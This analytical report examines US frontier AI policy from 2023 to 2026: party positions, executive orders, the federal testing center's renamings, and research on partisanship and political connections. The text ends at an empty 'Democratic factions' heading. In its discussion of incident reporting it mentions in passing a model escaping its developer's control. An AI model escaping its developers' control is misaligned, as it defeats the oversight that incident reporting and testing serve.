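# Party Politics and Company Relationships in United States Policy on Frontier AI, 2023–2026

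## Frontier AI, the federal institutions and the main events since 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. People can use a general-purpose model for almost any task involving language or code, from drafting a contract to checking a bank's network for security flaws. The American builders are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (with its laboratory DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use. In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a single agreement with the leaders of six companies. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia.

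In an industry of that size, it is hard to distinguish AI policy from a dispute or deal with one company. This raises two questions about American policy since 2023. How closely do positions on regulating frontier AI follow party lines? How much do outcomes depend on government relations, meaning a company's own dealings with officials through meetings, contracts, donations, lobbying and disputes?

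Staff of the California Assembly describe frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) explains that California's SB 53, the first state law aimed at frontier developers, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The law places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

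Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed officials to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through classified tests of hacking ability, and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of that determination. A developer can work out for itself whether the Californian law applies, but it has to ask the government whether its model is covered by the federal order.

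### What "regulating" can mean

Politicians who call for regulation may mean very different things, the mildest of which is disclosure. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Brookings. An incident report is a notice to the authorities that something has gone wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The National Law Review reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier companies to send Congress such notices within 48 hours of detection.

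Testing before release goes further, because someone other than the developer examines the model while it can still be held back. Under Trump's June 2026 order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, but they are not required to. Auditors examine the company as well as the model, checking whether the company's controls exist and work. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release.

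Liability rules let courts hold developers responsible after an AI system causes harm. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when a system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's approval before it could proceed. Some Democrats favour licences modelled on bank charters. Trump administration officials at one point spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the June order expressly forbids mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press. A pause, the most drastic of these tools, would stop all developers from training or releasing models above a certain level, for a fixed time or until they met stated conditions.

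The tools also differ in how much discretion they give officials. A duty to report incidents within a set time leaves officials little to decide, whereas licensing requires them to decide on each application.

### Who can act

Congress writes federal statutes, and the Senate is the harder chamber for a frontier AI bill to pass. Senate rules require 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills, so a minority can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will hold 56 Senate seats, according to The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*. Even with every Democrat in favor, a bill would need four Republican votes to end debate. After passing both chambers, it would need the president's signature or, if vetoed, a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 67 votes in a full Senate. Democrats are divided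 over changing the filibuster, as Greene (2026) reported in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* Abolishing it would not affect the president's veto power.

Sponsors therefore look to attach their measure to a must-pass bill, one that few members are willing to see fail, such as the annual defense bill. A majority also has powers that need no new AI law. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, lists hearings, subpoenas, conditions on agency budgets and the confirmation of nominees.

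The president's usual instrument is the executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. It does not make law and cannot by itself displace a state statute, as a commentary on JD Supra explains, and a later president can revoke it. Much of the executive's power over AI companies lies instead in executive discretion, officials' freedom to decide a case without a new vote in Congress. After the 2026 election, the Commerce Department still grants or refuses export licences, and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, still chooses its suppliers.

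States may pass their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them (preemption). New York and Illinois have followed California's SB 53, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Courts can suspend or strike down what any of these bodies do, but only after someone sues. The federal government can intervene in such a case, as the Justice Department did when xAI challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (law firm Pillsbury, 2026).

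### General rules and company-specific decisions

A general rule is a law or regulation that applies to every company meeting a stated condition. An example would be an act of Congress requiring every developer that spends more than $1 billion on training a model to give the model to outside testers 60 days before release. A company-specific decision is a licence, contract, ban or exemption that officials grant to or impose on one named company. The commerce secretary would be making such a decision by excusing a hypothetical developer, Alder Systems, from the testing requirement for a year.

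The distinction between them is not always clear. Legislators can draft a condition that only one company meets, and officials can decide a single case by published criteria that would have produced the same result for any other applicant. The agreement of September 2026 falls somewhere in between, because six named companies signed it but the text calls on "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to adopt the same controls. For each event listed below, it is useful to ask whether another company in the same position would have been treated the same way.

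### Timeline

- **September 2023:** Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opens the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings with company heads and critics.
- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **September 2024:** California governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- **January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order and signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to AI.
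- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strike a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **8 December 2025:** Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip in China.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws.
- **March 2026:** The Defense Department designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets it exclude a supplier.
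- **March 2026:** The White House publishes a framework for a national AI law.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary testing of frontier models.
- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department temporarily imposes export restrictions affecting Anthropic.
- **29 September 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14434, on the official name for AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies.
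- **October 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate.
- **3 December 2026:** The White House, Reuters reports, gives the six companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

### The federal testing body: AISI, CAISI, CAISSI

The federal office that tests frontier models has changed its name twice since 2023. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department announced two days after Biden's order. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The Department of Commerce (2023) asked it to develop standards for safety and testing and ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and to research emerging risks and known impacts. The institute relied on companies' agreement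 for access to their models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI industry's main point of contact in government. The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess Chinese and other rival systems, and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Its tasks no longer included content authentication.

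Accounts differ on how much changed when the center was renamed. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao is right about the scope, but MacKenzie's account fits the center's testing better. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff could see what the models could do.

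The second renaming followed Executive Order 14434, in which Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October 2026 the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

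In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the center's director, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said only that the department had decided on someone else. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that the White House had forced Burns out because of his time at Anthropic, with which the administration was in open conflict. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Fall resigned in July, and the head of NIST has since run the center as acting director.

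The next dispute was over whether the center could publish its test results. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that it had been ordered to stop. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) asked them to let the center publish as much of its research as possible, partly because its earlier reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the center had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's site carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about evaluation methods.

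Control has also moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could now soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others replied that the office, which has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, might gain money and standing by being closer to the president.

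Party explains part of this history well. The word "safety" was dropped and the brief narrowed after the White House changed hands. But the removal of Burns, the curbs on publication and the new reporting line all happened under one Republican administration, and a Republican senator was among those who objected.

### Two claims to test

The first claim is that party affiliation alone predicts fairly accurately whether a Democratic or Republican politician or voter wants binding rules for frontier AI. Votes in which most members of both parties vote the same way would count against this claim, as would divisions within a party as wide as the gap between the parties. A party that changes its view whenever its president does is harder to judge, because affiliation would still predict its members' position on any given day, but we would learn little about what the party believes.

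The second claim is that a company's relations with the executive predict outcomes. Supporting it requires evidence that two companies with similar products and conduct were on different terms with the White House and were then treated differently. The claim would be weaker if companies on bad terms with the administration got the same licences and contracts as those on good terms, or if officials were applying a written standard equally to every company. Court rulings also matter, because a judge who reverses a decision limits the effect of good or bad relations.

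The main difficulty is timing. Bad relations with officials may lead to a ban, but a ban also damages relations, so the evidence has to show how a company stood with officials before they decided its case. The other difficulty is that the company's own conduct may explain the decision. If a company refuses a contract term that its rivals accept, the government can say that it acted on the refusal and would have treated any other company the same way. With only about half a dozen companies to compare, there may be no second refusal against which to check that claim.

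Neither claim excludes the other. Party could settle what politicians say about general rules while company-specific decisions go by other considerations altogether.

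## Theories of how an issue becomes partisan and when political access matters

Well before frontier AI existed, political scientists and economists were studying how an issue comes to divide Democrats from Republicans and, in a separate body of research, when a company's ties to officials change what it gets from them. They studied these questions through older subjects, from racial desegregation to tariffs.

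### Issue evolution and elite cues

Most policy disputes never reach voters. In *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1986) used racial desegregation to study how a few disputes grow so contentious and last so long that they change what the parties stand for, a process they call issue evolution. In 1945, Republicans in Congress were more liberal on race than Democrats, because southerners dominated the Democrats. By 1980, the parties had swapped positions.

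Carmines and Stimson scored the parties' votes on desegregation year by year and compared them with national surveys. In their account, politicians move first, and voters then notice that the parties differ. People who care strongly about the issue come to like one party more and the other less. The parties' supporters take opposite sides on the issue only after that.

The dates fit this order. The Senate parties began to shift in 1959, after an election in which liberal Democrats replaced many liberal northern Republicans. In 1960, 56% of survey respondents still saw no difference between the parties on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, and the rest split almost evenly over which party would do more. Sorting among voters first became visible in 1963. In the statistical model, Senate votes helped predict voters' alignment four years later. Awareness of the parties' positions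 had no effect of its own once the model included feelings towards the parties, so voters who know that the parties differ but do not care should keep the same party.

These findings come from one issue and about 15 surveys, and Carmines and Stimson filled the gaps by assuming that perceptions and feelings did not change between elections. They compare the process to natural selection because politicians send far more signals than voters respond to, and nobody can predict which ones will get a response. The theory therefore describes the order of events if AI becomes a party issue, but does not predict whether it will become one. On some issues, the pressure has instead come from below, as it did when the religious right pushed Republican politicians.

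If AI follows the desegregation pattern, party-line votes in Congress should appear before a wide partisan gap among voters. With the same lag, a split that opened in Congress in 2025 would reach voters around 2029, though it could happen sooner because news travels faster now than in 1959. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws suggests that Congress had not yet fully split along party lines. AI may instead divide each party internally, which is how Saunders (2026) interprets the current factions in *AIPolitics 18*, a blog post on party realignment.

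Voters pick up these differences through elite cues, signals from a party's leaders that its supporters use to form an opinion. Someone with no view on testing thresholds for AI models may adopt the view of a president they trust. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two survey experiments in which party endorsements influenced respondents more, and the quality of the arguments influenced them less, when the parties were described as far apart.

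John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the standard account of how political leaders shape public opinion. Zaller conceded in a later essay, *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, that the book had understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. If voters mostly follow their party's leaders, Republican voters should change their minds about AI when a Republican president changes course. But a worry such as losing one's job to AI should persist in both parties, whatever their leaders say, if it is one of the opinions Zaller described in the later essay.

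### Partisan triggers in early state AI laws

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined AI policy before many politicians had taken sides. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it by early 2022, a response rate of about 2%. They also used votes, hearings and testimony to trace AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

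Legislators of both parties wanted action. Some 65% preferred to start regulating at once rather than wait, and 96% thought AI needed careful management, but the parties differed over how to do it and over particular uses:

| Position in the survey | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% | 9 |
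| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating labor | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |

Republicans were also 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise, and they ranked private companies much higher among the groups worth listening to. But the main division, between innovation on one side and ethics and regulation on the other, had little to do with party. It accounted for 54% of the variation when Jacobson and colleagues analysed 12 of the questions together. A second pattern, in which party did matter, accounted for 21%.

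The framework used to interpret the survey and the laws has four possible "partisan triggers", drawn from earlier research on policymaking. These are features of a bill that can set off a party fight: how its sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy area the bill falls into.

Idaho's law concerned software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Its Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias existed, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept public access to the tools' data and documentation. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, agreement between the parties depended on what a bill required. Both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must notify job applicants and get their consent before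 AI reviews their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though the bill had no enforcement provisions.

Colorado passed its 2021 law on insurers' use of AI on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for drastic changes, a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics appeared. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools was tougher but won more Republican votes. Six academics backed it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

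Jacobson and colleagues think that covering schools also helped the 2022 bill, by making it more than a policing bill. They call this tactic subsystem shopping, in which advocates look for the policy area where a new measure will meet least resistance. A policy subsystem is the group of officials, lobby groups and experts who regularly deal with one area, such as insurance or criminal justice. Idaho's sponsor did something similar by talking about technology and constitutional rights instead of bail reform. He had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Republican legislators may therefore favor regulation when AI threatens an established industry.

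The study provides limited evidence about frontier AI because legislators answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the questionnaire's examples of AI included spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis. Nobody from California or Texas took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, against 54% of all state legislators, which leaves only about 43 Democrats. With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points, so the absence of a significant difference is weak evidence of agreement between the parties. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they miss any that party conflict killed. The two Colorado bills also differed in too many ways to show whether the academics, the schools or the weak industry lobby won over Republicans.

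The triggers still yield predictions to check in later sections. Incident reporting and disclosure should attract votes from both parties, while licensing or a large new agency should divide them. A bill about discrimination should lose Republican support sooner than one about secrecy. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a notice requirement as a first step and Republicans accept it to prevent stronger rules. If they are right, early bipartisan votes on AI are weak evidence of how members would vote on binding rules.

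### Quiet politics and the value of connections

Politicians have little reason to fight over issues that voters ignore. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper based his theory of business power on this observation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands and argued that managers usually got the rules they wanted because the public paid little attention. He attributed their influence more to lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise than to donations. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians must answer to voters and managers' advantage shrinks.

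On this view, AI companies should do better in obscure technical decisions than in well-publicised votes. But Culpepper studies business as a group and does not explain why one company would do better than its rival. Economists have approached that question by estimating the value of a political connection, often from share prices on days when news suddenly makes the connection more or less valuable.

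In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), Fisman tracked the shares of 79 listed Indonesian companies through six episodes of rumoured bad news about President Suharto's health between 1995 and 1997. A consulting firm had rated the country's largest business groups from 1 to 5 by their dependence on political connections, and Fisman applied these ratings to the companies. The more dependent companies lost more every time. For each 1% fall in the market, one extra step on the scale added about 0.28 percentage points to a company's loss.

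To estimate the full value of connections, Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had died suddenly. The most common answer was 20%, which implies a loss of about 5.8 percentage points per step on the dependency scale, or 23 points between the least and most dependent companies. This estimate is the weak part of the study because it relies on the bankers' guess and extrapolates to an event far more severe than any in the data.

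*The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) found that political connections also had a large effect in the United States, where presidents face many more checks than Suharto did in Indonesia. On 21 November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. Shares in financial companies with ties to Geithner then rose by about 6% after one full trading day and 12% after ten, relative to other financial companies. The paper measured ties in three ways: meetings with Geithner, shared membership of nonprofit boards, and a New York City headquarters. When tax problems threatened the nomination in January 2009, the connected companies lost value, but less than they had gained.

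Acemoglu and colleagues rule out corruption and suggest that investors expected a secretary acting in haste, with wide discretion and little oversight, to rely on people he already knew. The main weakness is that share prices reflect investors' expectations, and investors may have been wrong about how Geithner would treat those companies. The result also does not hold for every powerful official, since an earlier study by Fisman and others, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, put the value of ties to Vice President Dick Cheney at zero. In the 2016 published version of the Geithner paper, Acemoglu and colleagues therefore conclude only that connections to top officials can matter greatly in a country with strong institutions, at least in an acute crisis when officials have unusual discretion.

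The closest parallel to an AI licence is the tariff exemption. From 2018 the first Trump administration taxed most imports from China and let importers apply to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative for exemptions, product by product. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed 7,015 applications, of which officials approved 14.6%. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's donations to Republicans raised its chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. The donations were from the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs, so the decisions cannot have caused them.

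Fotak and colleagues ran the same test on the Commerce Department's exemptions from the steel and aluminum tariffs. An inspector general, an official who audits a department from within, oversaw that process, and the public could comment on applications. Donations and lobbying had no effect on approval. The comparison suggests that oversight can stop connections from helping applicants, but officials also granted almost 89% of the steel and aluminum requests in the sample, so applicants had much less need for favors.

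Companies that donate to Republicans may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Fotak and colleagues checked several other explanations, including industry, home state and number of employees, and the results for donations held up, though the result for lobbying was less robust. Their data also come from a single administration, whose stated criteria mattered more than politics. Officials almost never exempted products that they considered strategically important to China. Hiring lobbyists with ties to the administration helped, but donating to Trump's inauguration made no detectable difference.

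### How access could decide outcomes for AI companies

Together these studies suggest how an AI company's success could come to depend on its relations with the government. Suppose no general rule states which models a developer may sell abroad. Alder Systems, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, then has to ask the Commerce Department for a licence, which officials can grant or refuse at their discretion. If the licence is worth billions of dollars, even a slightly better chance of getting it justifies heavy spending on lobbyists, donations and meetings. Its rivals have the same incentive, so any company that stops spending risks putting itself at a disadvantage.

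The incentive to seek political access equals the gain in the chance of approval, times the value of each approval, times the number of applications. Fotak and colleagues estimate that an exemption added about $51 million to the market value of the median company, and the average applicant filed about 19 applications. A gain of 3.94 percentage points in the chance of approval is then worth about $39 million to that company. Frontier AI companies face fewer decisions, but each can be worth far more. A clear general rule would leave officials little to decide, so access would barely change the chance of approval.

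The tariff results also show that the effects of party and access can be hard to separate. Officials appear to have judged companies partly by which party they had funded, so an AI company might fare badly because of its quarrel with the White House, its Democratic donors, or both.

A rival explanation is that officials favor companies for their capabilities. A general wants the model that performs best on military tasks, and a trade official may license the chipmaker whose sales do most for American industry. Such companies will also have excellent access because officials seek them out, which makes it hard to separate the effect of access from that of capability. Fisman saw the same difficulty in Indonesia, where good managers may also be good at making political friends. A company that the government cannot replace may even be able to quarrel publicly with officials without losing their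 favor.

To separate the two explanations, we need cases in which either relations or capability changed while the other did not. Capability is a poor explanation if officials drop a supplier soon after a political dispute while its product is still the best available. It is a better one if a company on bad terms with the White House keeps its contracts until a competitor has a better product. In the tariff study, lobbying might help because it gives officials better information about a company, but that does not easily explain why donations to the opposition hurt.

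The table sets out what each explanation predicts for the evidence in the following sections.

| Evidence | Party decides | Access decides | Capability decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Most Democrats and most Republicans oppose each other on binding rules | Congress passes few general rules and leaves cases to officials | No clear prediction |
| Opinion | The partisan gap widens after leaders take opposite sides | Public opinion has little effect on licences and contracts | Public opinion has little effect on licences and contracts |
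| Money | Each side of the AI debate funds mainly one party | Companies court whoever holds the White House and switch when it changes hands | Spending does not predict outcomes among equally capable companies |
| Company outcomes | Treatment changes when the White House changes parties | Similar companies fare differently according to their earlier relations with officials, less so under outside oversight | The best products win regardless of relations, until a rival overtakes them |

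## What the parties and their factions say in platforms, plans and speeches

Carmines and Stimson argue in their account of issue evolution that politicians divide before voters do. A party split over frontier AI should therefore appear first in platforms, presidential plans and leaders' speeches, which showed little division in 2023.

### The bipartisan start of 2023

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, argued that AI "must lie outside the typical partisan fights of Congress". He chose another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, to lead the effort with him. His speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, made innovation the "north star" and added four aims: security, accountability, protection of democratic foundations, and explainability,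 which means users can learn why a system gave a particular answer.

That September, Schumer opened the first AI Insight Forum by telling company heads and critics that government had to require safeguards because some companies would never adopt them voluntarily (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, prepared text). After nine forums, the four senators published a 31-page roadmap in May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). It recommended at least $32 billion for non-defense AI innovation but few specific regulations (The Hill, *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap*).

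Two other senators had already proposed much stricter terms. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, circulated five principles for "corporate guardrails" in June 2023, according to Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* (2023). In September he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a joint framework. Its text is in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

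That framework would have required developers to register any model as sophisticated as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, with a new independent oversight body. To obtain a licence, they would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could have audited developers, and people harmed by their models could have sued. Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not have protected developers. The two senators also wanted export controls on advanced models and chips bound for China and Russia, watermarks on deepfakes, and a right to human review of adverse AI decisions.

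Blumenthal hoped to have legislation ready by the end of 2023 (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). Congress never enacted the framework, and three years later he and Hawley were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Jacobson and colleagues' study of state legislators suggests that licensing and a new agency should reduce Republican support. Hawley is an exception, but his support alone is little evidence of what other Republicans think.

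### Biden's order, the 2024 platforms and Trump's reversal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 about seven weeks after the framework appeared. The order gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*), but only a few applied directly to frontier developers. The most important was a reporting duty in section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

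Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training of powerful models. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

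Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach the general threshold (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds). Section 4.2 did not require developers to wait for approval, so Alder Systems could have trained and released its model as long as it filed the reports. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have required the company to get a licence.

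Trump began promising to scrap Biden's AI order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024), and Republicans wrote the promise into their platform in July 2024. In the platform's two sentences on AI, they pledged to repeal the order, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (Republican Party, 2024). The passage doesn't mention testing or catastrophic risk. At the convention, delegates told a reporter that they wanted policies on privacy, misinformation and workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024). These interviews suggest that some active Republicans wanted more than repeal, though the delegates were not a representative sample.

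In their platform, Democrats called for regulation to close the gap between innovation and "the development of rules of the road", as quoted by GZERO Media. They also promised to avoid a race to the bottom in which countries hostile to democracy would shape the future. Their presidential candidate, Kamala Harris, told the convention that America, not China, would win "the competition for the 21st century". Both parties wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, and their open disagreement was about federal rules.

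Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the legal reference site CounselStack. Within days he issued Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The White House's stated reason, in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), was that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control".

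Trump also ordered an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025. Its opening, reproduced in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The table compares Biden's order with the 2025 documents, using the plan's text from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

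| Subject | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order and plan, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Compulsory above 10²⁶ operations | No such duty | Dropped |
| Testing for cyber and biological threats | Federal guidelines; companies must report results | Federal evaluations and guidelines, without compulsion | Kept in voluntary form |
| Facilities for testing AI | Energy Department and National Science Foundation to help provide them | Same two agencies to invest in them | Kept |
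| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | NIST to add a guide to generative AI | NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change | Kept, but edited |
| State AI laws | No measures against them | Agencies to consider limiting AI funds for states with burdensome rules | New |

The conflict is sharpest over whether the government should compel companies to act. The law firm Steptoe found that most of the safety measures in the Trump administration's plan were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations. Trump's officials still wrote in the plan that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood," and they proposed a Defense Department research program on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. California's SB 53 uses the compute threshold from Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

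The plan added a demand that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". On paper the rule applies to all such developers alike, but officials have far more room to decide whether a model is objective than whether its training used more than a set number of computing operations.

### Republican factions

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, is among the deregulators closest to the technology industry. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading laboratories had called for a slower pace, Sacks replied that they could slow down on their own without using Washington to hold back competitors (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson took the same position on 15 September, adding that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed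 a moratorium on development (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Johnson did not rule out legislation, and two days earlier he had offered to recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution".

Populist Republicans are more suspicious of the companies. Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk" by September 2026. On 15 September, Steve Bannon, a Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both called for restrictions at an event in Washington. Florida governor Ron DeSantis, another populist Republican, has sought AI rules in his state.

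Their reasons vary. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* describes Republicans who fear job losses and social upheaval. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, however, objected in June 2025 to a proposed ban on state AI laws as a violation of states' rights. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life, told NPR in June 2026 that Congress, influenced by technology lobbyists, had done nothing while Texas, Florida and Utah held companies to account.

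China hawks put rivalry with Beijing first, but their views on regulation differ. In July 2025, Senator Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the ban on state AI laws, arguing that China does not regulate AI province by province. Senator Ted Budd cited the same rivalry in the June 2026 letter defending the publication of federal test results. Hawks also favor export controls on chips, which were in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework in 2023. According to MeriTalk, these controls are now a priority of James Talarico, a newly elected Democratic senator from Texas.

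Individual politicians can also depart from their party's or faction's position. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said in September 2026 that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had shown that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Michigan is a swing state, so his statement may reflect its voters' views as much as the Republican Party's.

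### Democratic factions

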